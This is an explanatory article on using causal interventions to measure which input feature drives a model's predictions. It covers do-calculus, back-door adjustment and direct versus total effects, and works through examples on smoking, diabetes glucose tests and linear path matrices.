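# Using causal interventions to find which input feature most drives a model's prediction

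## How does setting a feature differ from observing it?

A predictive model is a rule that turns measured facts about a case into a number. For example, a hospital's risk model might take a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status and return a probability of lung disease. Each input is a feature, written X1, X2 and so on. The output is the prediction, Ŷ, which estimates the outcome, Y (here, whether the patient develops lung disease). After training on past records, the formula usually stays the same, and the model is then a fixed predictor. The people who use the model or are responsible for it want to know which feature drives its predictions most.

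A feature may correlate with a model's predictions without driving them, because people who differ in one feature usually differ in others too. A gap in average predictions between people with high and low values of a feature may therefore come from another feature. The user wants to know how the prediction would change if somebody changed the feature. That question belongs to causal inference, the study of the consequences of interventions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions that purely associational analysis does not. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a widely used way of writing down those assumptions.

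### Causal models and causal graphs

Pearl starts from the structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) lists the model's parts: background variables U, which the model leaves unexplained; observed variables V; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. The functions determine V from U, so all the randomness comes from U.

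The equations describe influence in one direction only, from cause to effect. If a disease X produces a symptom Y, one can write y = βx + u, where β is the strength of the effect and u covers everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra also allows x = (y − u)/β, but no process in the body corresponds to that equation. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with solving this problem in the 1920s by adding a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The modern version is the causal graph, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. The graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows, because leaving an arrow out claims that there is no direct influence, whereas including one only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be weak or nil.

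In a causal graph, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. Hot weather, for example, raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise together although neither affects the other. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as the electrical circuit does between a light switch and the bulb. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as a salary that depends on years of schooling and years in the profession. All three examples come from the introductory textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016).

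### Yellow fingers, observed and set

Take a risk model that returns 0.30 for smokers and 0.05 for everyone else. Finger colour is also among its inputs, but the formula makes no use of it. A quarter of people smoke, and 80% of smokers and 10% of the others have yellow fingers. Write S = 1 for a smoker and F = 1 for yellow fingers. The structural causal model is then:

S = U_S

F = f(S, U_F)

Ŷ = 0.30 if S = 1, and 0.05 if S = 0

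U_S stands for whatever leads a quarter of people to smoke, and U_F for whatever else colours fingers, such as paint or turmeric. The graph has arrows from S to F and from S to Ŷ, so smoking is a confounder of finger colour and the prediction. Someone who had not seen the formula would also have to allow for an arrow from F to Ŷ, because the program takes finger colour as an input.

The population falls into four groups:

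| Group | Share of people | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with yellow fingers | 20% | 0.30 |
| Smokers without | 5% | 0.30 |
| Non-smokers with yellow fingers | 7.5% | 0.05 |
| Non-smokers without | 67.5% | 0.05 |

Observing finger colour means conditioning on it, which here means averaging the predictions for only the people who happen to have yellow fingers. They make up 27.5% of the population, and 72.7% of them smoke, so their average prediction is 0.727 × 0.30 + 0.273 × 0.05 = 0.232. Only 6.9% of the people without yellow fingers smoke, and their average is 0.067. The observed gap is 0.165, which is large for a feature that the formula does not use.

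Setting finger colour is a different operation, and Pearl writes it do(F = 1). It takes four steps.

1. Delete the equation for F. Finger colour no longer depends on smoking, or on anything else.
2. Put the chosen value in its place, F = 1.
3. Leave every other equation alone. A quarter of people still smoke, and the model still returns 0.30 for them and 0.05 for the rest.
4. Recompute the prediction in the altered model.

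The average is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1125. Setting F = 0 instead leaves this calculation unchanged, so the causal effect is zero. Painting everyone's fingers yellow would not change anyone's risk score. Because finger colour affects no other feature here, the result is zero under every meaning of "the effect of a feature".

In general, if M is the original model and M_x the model after these changes, Pearl defines the effect of the intervention by

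P_M(y | do(x)) = P_{M_x}(y)

or in words, the probability of y under do(x) is the ordinary probability of y in the altered model. On the graph, the first step erases every arrow that points into the variable. For finger colour that removes the arrow from smoking, and with it the only connection between the fingers and the prediction. Conditioning erases nothing. As *The Effects of Interventions* (2016), a chapter of the same textbook, explains, it narrows the view to a subset of cases and leaves the system as it was.

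Step 3 assumes that the equations are autonomous, which means that replacing one leaves the rest intact. It also assumes that the intervention has no side effects. Pearl and colleagues mention a patient forced to take a drug against religious objections, who may recover differently from one who takes it willingly. Similarly, if the yellow paint disgusted people so much that they gave up cigarettes, painting fingers would lower the average prediction, and the structural model would need another arrow to represent that effect.

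Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, applied the distinction to the inputs of a trained model. Observing that X1 has a certain value also shifts the distribution of the other features, if they share a cause with it. Setting X1 leaves the other features with their usual joint distribution, including the dependences among themselves. The paper's simplest example is like the yellow-fingers example, but with perfect correlation. Two binary features always take the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the function returns the first. The average output is 1 when the second feature is observed to be 1, and 0 when it is observed to be 0, so the second feature seems to determine the output, although the function ignores it. When the second feature is set instead, the average output is 1/2 for either value.

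### Computing the effect from records

The four steps above used the equations for smoking and for the prediction. An analyst often has only records of people's features and the model's predictions, and can't intervene by painting anyone's fingers. The analyst can still calculate the effect of an intervention from such records, as the yellow-fingers numbers illustrate.

Start with the observed average and split it by smoking:

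E[Ŷ | F = 1] = Σ_s E[Ŷ | F = 1, S = s] · P(S = s | F = 1)

E stands for an average, and the sum runs over smokers and non-smokers. This is the calculation that gave 0.232. Now split the average in the altered model in the same way, with a subscript m to mark its quantities:

E[Ŷ | do(F = 1)] = Σ_s E_m[Ŷ | F = 1, S = s] · P_m(S = s | F = 1)

Nobody has records from the altered model, but each term on the right equals something in the original one. The equation for Ŷ is the same in both, so E_m[Ŷ | F = 1, S = s] = E[Ŷ | F = 1, S = s]. In the altered model finger colour has no causes, which makes it independent of smoking, so P_m(S = s | F = 1) is just P_m(S = s). And since the equation for smoking has not changed either, P_m(S = s) = P(S = s). Substituting all this gives, for either finger colour f,

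E[Ŷ | do(F = f)] = Σ_s E[Ŷ | F = f, S = s] · P(S = s)

which is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.1125, as before. Compare it with the formula for the observed average and only the weights differ. Conditioning gives smokers the weight they have among yellow-fingered people, 72.7%, and intervening gives them their weight in the whole population, 25%.

This is the back-door adjustment formula. For any variables X and Y and a suitable set of other variables Z it reads

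P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

and the right-hand side contains no do, so ordinary data suffice to estimate it. (Y here is whichever variable one cares about, a prediction or an outcome.)

The correction can reverse a gap as well as shrink it to zero. Pearl and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug trial in which 700 patients chose whether to take the drug. Recovery rates were higher with the drug than without it among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). Yet when the patients are pooled, the recovery rate is about 78% with the drug and 83% without, because women took it far more often than men and recovered less often whether or not they took it. Adjusting for gender weights the two groups by their share of all patients and gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, a benefit of five percentage points where the raw comparison shows a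 harm of about the same size. A feature ranking built on the raw comparison would get the effect's sign wrong as well as its magnitude.

### Which variables to adjust for

The formula is correct only for some choices of Z, and earlier statistical practice had no dependable way to pick them. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) proposed using the graph to determine whether the available assumptions are enough to obtain a causal effect from nonexperimental data and, if so, to derive the expression for it.

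The adjustment formula can be used if the set Z meets the back-door criterion. A path in the graph is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow into X, as in F ← S → Ŷ. These paths carry association between X and Y, but not any effect of X on Y. Z meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains no descendant of X, which is any variable that X affects directly or through other variables.

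Conditioning on a set of variables Z blocks a path if Z includes a confounder or mediator on that path. A path that contains a collider is also blocked if Z leaves out the collider and everything the collider affects.

The direct causes of X always meet the criterion, if the analyst has measured them. Often some are unmeasured, and the analyst can adjust for another variable instead. In one of the textbook's graphs, a patient's socioeconomic status affects both the decision to take a drug and the patient's weight, and weight affects recovery. The study recorded weight but not socioeconomic status. Weight lies on the only back-door path (drug ← status → weight → recovery), so adjusting for it is enough.

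Analysts shouldn't adjust for descendants of the treatment because some of them are mediators, the variables through which the treatment affects the outcome. Suppose a drug helps people recover by lowering their blood pressure. An analyst who compares treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure at the end of the study leaves out part of the drug's effect. Pearl and colleagues use this example, where the analyst should adjust for nothing, to warn against adjusting for every available variable.

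Colliders are harder to anticipate. Suppose we toss two fair coins repeatedly. Knowing how the first landed gives no information about the second. If we keep only the tosses in which at least one coin landed tails, we are conditioning on a collider, because both coins affect whether a toss is kept. Three equally likely results remain: heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second shows tails only half the time. The coins are now associated within the selected tosses, even though neither influences the other. Pearl uses the same example to illustrate Berkson's paradox, the general name for this phenomenon. Salary is also a collider when schooling and experience both affect it. Among people with the same salary, those with less schooling will tend to have more years in the job, even if the two are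 unrelated in the population. An employer who trains a model only on the people it hired has also conditioned on a collider, if schooling and experience both helped them get hired.

One variable can be both a confounder and a collider, which a correlation table would not reveal. In another graph from the textbook, Z affects both X and Y, so it must be adjusted for. But Z also has two causes, E, which affects X, and A, which affects Y. Adjusting for Z alone closes the path X ← Z → Y but opens X ← E → Z ← A → Y. Adjusting for Z together with either E or A closes both paths.

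Besides the graphical condition, there is a practical one. The records must contain every combination of X and Z that enters the sum. The yellow-fingers population contains all four combinations. In the example of identical features from Janzing and colleagues, half the combinations are missing because no case has a 0 in one feature and a 1 in the other, so the records alone don't determine the effect. With a fixed predictor, unlike in a drug trial, one can enter a missing combination and read off the output.

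When an unmeasured confounder leaves a back-door path open, a causal effect can sometimes be estimated another way. Pearl and colleagues invent a deliberately unrealistic data set in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have lung cancer. An unmeasured genotype may affect both smoking and cancer, so back-door adjustment is impossible. But if smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the genotype does not affect tar directly, the effect can be estimated in two steps. The first step estimates the effect of smoking on tar, which accumulates in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. The second estimates the effect of tar on cancer, adjusting for smoking, which gives cancer rates of 55% with tar and 50% without. Combining these estimates gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everybody smoked and 50.25% if nobody did, so smoking raises the risk of cancer even though the smokers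 in these data have much less of it.

The back-door formula and this "front-door" formula are special cases of the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Pearl reports that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the do from an expression, the observed distribution and the graph do not determine the expression's value. Finding it then requires an experiment or a further assumption.

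### When observing is enough

Conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same distribution over Y when no back-door path from X to Y is open. The empty set then satisfies the back-door criterion, so the adjustment formula has no variables to sum over and reduces to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

Setting and observing give the same result for smoking itself, because no arrow enters S and there was nothing to delete. The average prediction is 0.30 both among smokers and when everybody is set to smoke, and the gap between smokers and non-smokers is 0.25 either way. Smoking therefore has an effect of 0.25, while finger colour has none. Smoking also ranks first by observed gap, but that ranking makes finger colour appear to matter about two-thirds as much.

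For a simple model, Pearl proves that observing X = x0 and setting it give the same average Y. Let Y = f(X, U_Y), with U_Y independent of X. Among cases with X = x0, the average of Y is the average of f(x0, U_Y). Because U_Y is independent of X, this equals the average of f(x0, U_Y) over the whole population, which is what do(X = x0) produces. With a confounder, the cases with X = x0 differ from the population in their U_Y, and the last step fails. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because a coin toss decides X, so no other variable affects it. With an open back-door path, the two averages may still be equal if several distortions happen to cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

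Whether a path is open depends on the graph, which the records alone cannot determine. Suppose yellow fingers caused smoking. The arrow between F and S would reverse, smoking would become a mediator, and no back-door path from F to Ŷ would remain. Setting finger colour would then shift the average prediction by the full 0.165, but the percentages in the table of four groups would not change. People reject this graph because of what they know about cigarettes, and more records of the same kind could not replace that knowledge. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data almost always underdetermine the answers to questions about interventions.

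With a fixed predictor, the equation for Ŷ needs no guesswork because it is software that anyone with access can run on any inputs. The structural model's other equations, which link the features to one another, describe the world outside the software, so they still have to come from experiments or knowledge of the subject.

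## Which effect of a feature is being asked about?

In the last example, finger colour affected no other feature, so the exact meaning of "the effect of finger colour" made no difference. Many features do affect others. Suppose a model uses the dose of a medicine, a patient's blood pressure and their heart rate to classify the patient as healthy or sick. If the dose has a large weight, a doctor might change the dose in the hope of a better classification. But a higher dose may also raise the model's other inputs, blood pressure and heart rate, and may harm the patient. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, use this example to warn against using weights to choose which feature to change.

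"The effect of the dose" could mean any of three quantities. In their definitions, f is the fixed predictor, x is the current dose, x′ is the new dose, and z is the other inputs.

The direct effect on the prediction is the change in the output when somebody alters the dose in the program's input and leaves the other inputs as they are:

f(x′, z) − f(x, z)

The total effect on the prediction is the change when somebody alters the dose that the patient takes, and the program then receives whatever blood pressure and heart rate result:

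E[Ŷ | do(X = x′)] − E[Ŷ | do(X = x)]

The effect on the outcome has the patient's actual health, Y, in place of the prediction:

E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

These can differ in size and in sign, and a feature with a large effect of one kind may have none of another.

### The prediction as a node in the graph

Blöbaum and Shimizu show how to put the outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ into one causal graph. They start from the graph of the real variables, which includes Y, and add Ŷ as a new node with an arrow from every input. In a linear model, the strength of each new arrow is the model's weight on that input. The direct effect of a feature on the prediction runs along the arrow from that feature to Ŷ. The total effect runs along all paths that follow the arrows from the feature to Ŷ, and the feature's effect on the outcome runs along all such paths to Y.

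The outcome Y and the model's prediction Ŷ usually have different causes. A model needs inputs that carry information about the outcome, and the outcome's consequences often carry a lot of it. Fever, for example, helps to predict an infection because the infection causes it. In the combined graph, one arrow runs from the infection to the fever and another from the fever to the prediction, so fever is a cause of the prediction but not of the infection.

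Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a simple example of this in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Students' grades depend on how many hours they studied, and a teacher uses the grades to estimate the hours. If the teacher gives a student a few extra points, the estimate goes up, but the student has not studied any longer.

### The feature and the number fed to the program

Nobody can raise a patient's dose and guarantee that their blood pressure stays the same, yet measuring the direct effect of the dose seems to require this. Janzing and colleagues get around the problem by splitting each feature into two variables: the real property of the person or object, X̃1, and the number that the program receives, X1. In ordinary use the two are equal, because somebody measures the property and enters the result. The graph therefore has an arrow from each real property to its input, and from each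 input to the output.

The real properties may affect one another or share causes in any way at all. The inputs do not affect one another, because typing a new number into one field leaves the other fields alone. An intervention on X1 cuts the arrow from X̃1 and changes nothing else upstream of the output. Any back-door path from X1 to the prediction must go through the real properties and come back through another input, as in

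X1 ← X̃1 → X̃2 → X2 → Ŷ

Adjusting for the other inputs blocks all such paths, and none of those inputs is a descendant of X1. The back-door criterion therefore holds whatever the arrows among the real properties look like, and the average prediction after the intervention is

E[Ŷ | do(X1 = x1)] = E[f(x1, X2, …, Xn)]

where the average on the right is over the usual joint distribution of the other inputs. To compute it, an analyst puts x1 into every record, runs the program and averages the outputs. The only causal knowledge this takes, as Janzing and colleagues point out, is that the inputs cause the output. It works even if the outcome causes the features, as with infection and fever.

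To measure the total effect, the analyst intervenes on the real property X̃1 instead. This may change X̃2, and therefore the value of X2, so the analyst has to know how the real properties affect one another.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although the doctor has asked for an empty stomach. The measured glucose is

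G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrates eaten (in grams, say), Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and C, Y and U are independent of one another. The graph is C → G ← Y, which makes glucose a collider. A model that predicts diabetes from G and C uses one feature that the disease affects and another that has nothing to do with the disease.

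The weights of the best linear predictor follow from these numbers. Subtract from G the part that breakfast explains, along with the constant:

R = G − 85 − 0.4·C = 40·Y + U

C is independent of both Y and U, so R contains everything that the two features reveal about the disease. The slope on R is the covariance of R and Y divided by the variance of R. Y has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the covariance is 40 × 0.1275 = 5.1. The variance of R is 1600 × 0.1275 + 100 = 304, and the slope is 5.1/304, or about 0.0168. Writing R out again gives G a weight of 0.0168 and C a weight of −0.4 × 0.0168 = −0.0067:

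Ŷ = −1.377 + 0.0168·G − 0.0067·C

If somebody adds 50 grams to the carbohydrate field and leaves the glucose field alone, the score falls by about 0.34. This is the direct effect, −0.0067 per gram. If the patient actually eats another 50 grams, the larger carbohydrate entry still lowers the score by about 0.34, but glucose also rises by 20, which raises the score by the same amount. The total effect per gram is −0.0067 + 0.4 × 0.0168 ≈ 0.

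For glucose, the direct and total effects are the same because glucose affects no other input. A drug that raised a patient's real glucose by 20 would raise the score by 0.34, and so would a typing error that added 20 to the recorded value. In this graph, no arrows lead from glucose or carbohydrates to diabetes, so changing either one would not affect whether the patient has the disease.

| Feature | Direct effect on the prediction | Total effect on the prediction | Effect on the disease |
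|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (G) | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0 |
| Carbohydrates (C) | −0.0067 | 0 | 0 |

Carbohydrates are a suppressor variable here, meaning a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but that a model uses to subtract noise from another feature. For a glucose reading of 129, the model gives a score of 0.05 if the patient ate 110 grams of carbohydrates and 0.72 if the patient ate 10, because only the larger breakfast is enough to explain the high reading.

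The zero total effect does not depend on the predictor being linear. Martin and Haufe's approximation to the true probability of diabetes also depends on the features only through G − 0.4·C, and eating more carbohydrates leaves that difference unchanged.

Martin and Haufe object to explanation methods that give carbohydrates negative relevance in this example, since a reader might wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. But the negative sign correctly describes the program, because entering a larger number for carbohydrates lowers the score.

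### Matching the effect to the purpose

Anyone auditing a program needs the direct effect, because it describes what the program does with its inputs. In the breakfast example, it shows that patients can lower their scores by exaggerating what they ate. A clinic worried about patients who skip the fast needs the total effect, which shows that their scores will not change on average if they report their breakfasts accurately. A doctor trying to prevent diabetes needs the effect on the outcome, and would have to look beyond both features.

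Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also argue that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. They compare two versions of the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all orders in which the features could be added. The interventional version sets the known features, and the observational version conditions on them. Setting features can give the program combinations of values that never occur in reality, while conditioning can credit features that the program ignores, like finger colour.

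Chen and colleagues use a bank's refusal of a loan as their example of when an explanation should be "true to the model". The applicant wants to know what would have to change for this model to approve the loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features using each of two versions of the Shapley value, then followed each ranking to reset up to ten features to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

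The set-up made this result likely. In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is β(x − μ), the weight times the feature's difference from its mean, and resetting the feature to its mean removes exactly that amount from the prediction. The experiment also changed inputs while holding the others fixed, so it measured direct effects. A real applicant who closed some bank accounts might also change other inputs, and would need the total effect to predict the new score.

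Chen and colleagues say that being "true to the data" matters when the model is only a means of learning about nature, as in a search for the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Ranking genes by the observational Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional one, because conditioning spreads credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped.

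Elastic Net, which itself spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values as the Lasso did with observational ones. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation for the Lasso took six hours.

An attribution that is true to the data in this sense still doesn't necessarily measure a feature's effect on the outcome. The simulation computed the drug response from the genes, so no gene could be a consequence of the response. But in the breakfast example, glucose is a consequence of the disease, and Martin and Haufe found that observational Shapley values give carbohydrates credit too.

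Conditioning can also help an auditor who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a feature that is not among its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data from a United States health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could use the same calculation to detect a model that uses stand-ins for a sensitive feature, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler analysis of correlations could do this too.

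*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes part of this division. It argues that observational values are true to the model as well as to the data, but still prefers interventional values for explaining a decision in court and observational values for explaining one in a hospital. It acknowledges that values built on causal relations would explain the result itself, but uses observational values because causal knowledge about the features is often unavailable. Using observational values instead of causal ones is a serious compromise for a doctor choosing a treatment, because of confounding.

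### When an effect on the prediction reveals an effect on the outcome

People often change one input to a model and read the new prediction as a forecast of what would happen in the world, which is correct under some conditions. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, a common plot that shows the model's average prediction after an intervention on one input, E[f(x1, X2, …, Xn)], for a range of values of x1. This average has the same form as Pearl's back-door formula, with the model's output in place of the average outcome among cases with the same features.

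The plot therefore shows the feature's effect on the outcome if the model predicts that average well and the other inputs meet the back-door criterion for the feature and the outcome. The criterion held automatically for the prediction, but for the outcome someone has to argue, from knowledge of the subject, that the other inputs block every back-door path and that the feature affects none of them. Carbohydrates fail this test because they affect glucose. Glucose fails because the disease causes it, and no adjustment can block an arrow that runs directly from the outcome to the feature.

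Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution affects none of the other features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that those features block all back-door paths. In three different models, predicted prices hardly change with the concentration of nitric oxides until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some confounding remains.

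Distance from the city's employment centres plausibly affects other features, including crime, so the plot cannot show the total effect of distance on prices. Zhao and Hastie judge that nothing else in the data affects location, so they read the total effect from the raw data, in which prices rise with distance. With the other features held fixed, the model's predicted prices fall with distance, mostly very close to the centre. Zhao and Hastie interpret this fall as a controlled direct effect, the effect of a feature on the outcome when its mediators stay at fixed values. Buyers seem to pay more to be near the centre when areas are otherwise the same, but areas at different distances usually differ in other ways.

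Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, give conditions for reading controlled direct effects from a model without knowing the causal graph among its inputs. The inputs must include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, and the model must have learned the outcome's probabilities correctly. Suppose X1 and X2 are the only direct causes of Y. Whether X1 affects X2 or X2 affects X1, fixing both leaves no open path by which a third variable could distort the comparison, so

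P(y | do(x1), do(x2)) = P(y | x1, x2)

An accurate model returns the right-hand side, so changing one input while holding the other fixed gives the controlled direct effect on the outcome. Hidden variables don't invalidate this result unless they are themselves direct causes of the outcome. The method assigns zero effect to a feature that works entirely through other inputs, however large its total effect.

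Li and colleagues use wine to illustrate the ban on features that are consequences of the outcome. Price helps to predict quality because better wine costs more, but price also depends on where the wine is sold. A model that uses price may therefore work well in one market and fail in another. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal this problem if all the data came from one market. Raising the price would also raise the predicted quality without improving the wine.

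Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a feature's average direct effect on the prediction marks it as a direct cause of the outcome. They prove that a non-zero effect does so, and a zero effect rules it out, if the following hold:

- no variable is unobserved, and the inputs include no consequences of the outcome;
- the model represents the outcome's probabilities exactly;
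- the data show no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies.

Unobserved causes weaken the result. If an input is a cause or effect of a hidden direct cause, it can stand in for that cause, but other features may then show an effect without being direct causes or stand-ins. If a hidden cause has no stand-in, the inference fails. In simulations with no hidden variables, the features with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes almost perfectly. With six hidden causes that had no stand-ins, both the agreement and the models' accuracy fell, the agreement to between 69% and 74%.

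High accuracy alone does not show that the conditions hold. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car-insurance data, and both reached 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects were those of direct causes of the cost, namely theft and damage to the car. In the random forest, accident severity had the fourth and fifth largest effects, although it was not a direct cause.

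The documentation of SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values for predictions, gives a simulated example of the inference failing. A model predicts whether customers will renew a subscription, and its predictions rise with the number of bugs a customer has reported. Customers with the greatest need for the product use it heavily, so they encounter and report more bugs, but they renew anyway. Their need is not among the inputs, so the model uses bug reports as a partial proxy for it. If the company introduced more bugs and customers reported them, the model would predict more renewals, but fewer customers would actually renew.

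## How is the effect on the prediction calculated when all relations are linear?

When every relation is linear, one extra unit of a feature always changes the average prediction by the same amount, so a single number describes the feature's total effect. Blöbaum and Shimizu give a method for calculating these numbers and acting on them. It has three steps:

1. Add the trained model to the causal graph, as a node Ŷ with an arrow from each input.
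2. Calculate every feature's total effect on Ŷ and choose the feature with the largest effect, ignoring signs.
3. Calculate the value to which somebody would have to set that feature to bring the average prediction to a chosen level.

### Three features, three rankings

Take three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

X2 = 0.6·X1 + N2

X3 = 0.5·X1 + 0.6·X2 + N3

N2 and N3 are independent noise, with variances of 0.64 and 0.03. The trained model receives all three features but gives X3 a weight of zero:

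Ŷ = 0.5·X1 + 0.8·X2

In a linear system, the total effect of a cause is the sum of its effects along every path to the outcome, and the effect along each path is the product of its arrow strengths (*Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment in Causal*, 2019). X1 has a total effect of 0.98 on the prediction, made up of 0.5 directly and 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8) through X2. The paths through X3 add nothing because the last arrow on each has a strength of zero. X2 has a total effect of 0.80, the same as its weight, and X3 has none.

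| Feature | Correlation with the prediction | Weight | Total effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.84 | 0.5 | **0.98** |
| X2 | 0.94 | **0.8** | 0.80 |
| X3 | **0.98** | 0 | 0 |

Each feature ranks first in one column. X3 has the highest correlation because 97% of its variance comes from X1 and X2, which it combines in much the same proportions as the model does. X2 has the largest weight, but raising X1 by one unit changes the prediction more than raising X2 by one unit does, because raising X1 also raises X2 by 0.6.

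A feature can have a total effect without being an input. If the model were 0.8·X2, X1 would still have a total effect of 0.48. Blöbaum and Shimizu warn that feature selection, which commonly drops inputs that add little accuracy, can remove factors with a large causal influence.

### The same calculation with matrices

Nobody would want to list every path by hand in a graph of 70 variables, but a matrix can do the same work. Blöbaum and Shimizu write b_ij for the strength of the arrow from Xj to Xi, so each row of the matrix B holds the direct causes of one variable:

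| B | from X1 | from X2 | from X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to X2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| to X3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model's weights form a vector, w = (0.5, 0.8, 0).

B contains the effects along single arrows. Its square, B², contains the effects along paths of two arrows. Here the only such path between features is X1 → X2 → X3, with an effect of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In general, as Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa (2011), in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation*, explain, the nth power contains the effects that pass through n − 1 other variables. Because the graph has no cycles, the powers eventually become zero, and their sum has a short form:

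I + B + B² + … = (I − B)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which counts a variable's effect on itself as 1. For the three features the sum is:

| (I − B)⁻¹ | from X1 | from X2 | from X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to X2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| to X3 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 1 |

The "from X1" column lists what happens when somebody sets X1 one unit higher: X1 rises by 1, X2 by 0.6 and X3 by 0.86. Multiplying each change by the model's weight and adding gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.86 = 0.98. To do this for all the columns at once, transpose the matrix, which turns its columns into rows, and multiply it by w:

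t = ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ w

The result is t = (0.98, 0.80, 0), and the largest absolute value belongs to X1.

The formula follows from the structural equations. With all means at zero, these are X = BX + N, where N is the vector of noise terms. Solving for X gives X = (I − B)⁻¹N, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the noise terms, and t_i is the weight on the noise in Xi. Setting Xi one unit higher affects the other variables in the same way as adding one unit of that noise, because in a graph without cycles the change cannot feed back into Xi.

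The transpose is easy to get wrong because authors differ on what the rows mean. *Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data* (2026) puts causes in the rows and effects in the columns, so the formula needs no transpose. Omitting the transpose with Blöbaum and Shimizu's layout gives 0.5, 1.1 and 0.91 for the three features. That puts X2 first and gives a large effect to X3, which the model does not use. The result can be checked quickly because a feature with no arrows to other variables must have a total effect equal to its weight.

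B also needs a row and a column for the outcome, because some effects on the prediction pass through it. Suppose a vaccine prevents an infection, the infection causes fever, and a model predicts the infection from the fever. The vaccine lowers the prediction along the path vaccine → infection → fever → Ŷ. The infection is not an input, so its entry in w is zero, but its arrows stay in B. The three-feature system can omit the outcome only if the outcome affects none of the features.

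### Total effects from regression

Blöbaum and Shimizu use regression to find the feature with the largest effect. For each feature, they regress the prediction on that feature and its direct causes, and the feature's coefficient is its total effect on the prediction. This works because the direct causes meet the back-door criterion. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, restates the general result that in a linear system, a regression coefficient equals the total effect if the other explanatory variables meet that criterion.

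Each feature therefore needs its own regression. X1 has no causes among the features, so the analyst regresses the prediction on X1 alone and gets a coefficient of 0.98. The regression for X2 also includes X1 and gives X2 a coefficient of 0.80. The regression for X3 also includes X1 and X2 and gives X3 a coefficient of 0. A single regression on all the features would give the same coefficients for X2 and X3, but it would give only the weight, 0.5, for X1 because it holds X2 fixed.

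Including the wrong variable can cause an even larger error. Suppose an analyst has no record of X2 and regresses the prediction on X1 and X3. Although X3 has no effect on the prediction, including it lowers the coefficient of X1 from 0.98 to −0.03, and X3 gets a coefficient of 1.18. This happens because, among cases with the same X3, those with a higher X1 tend to have a lower X2, which cancels the effect of the higher X1 on the prediction.

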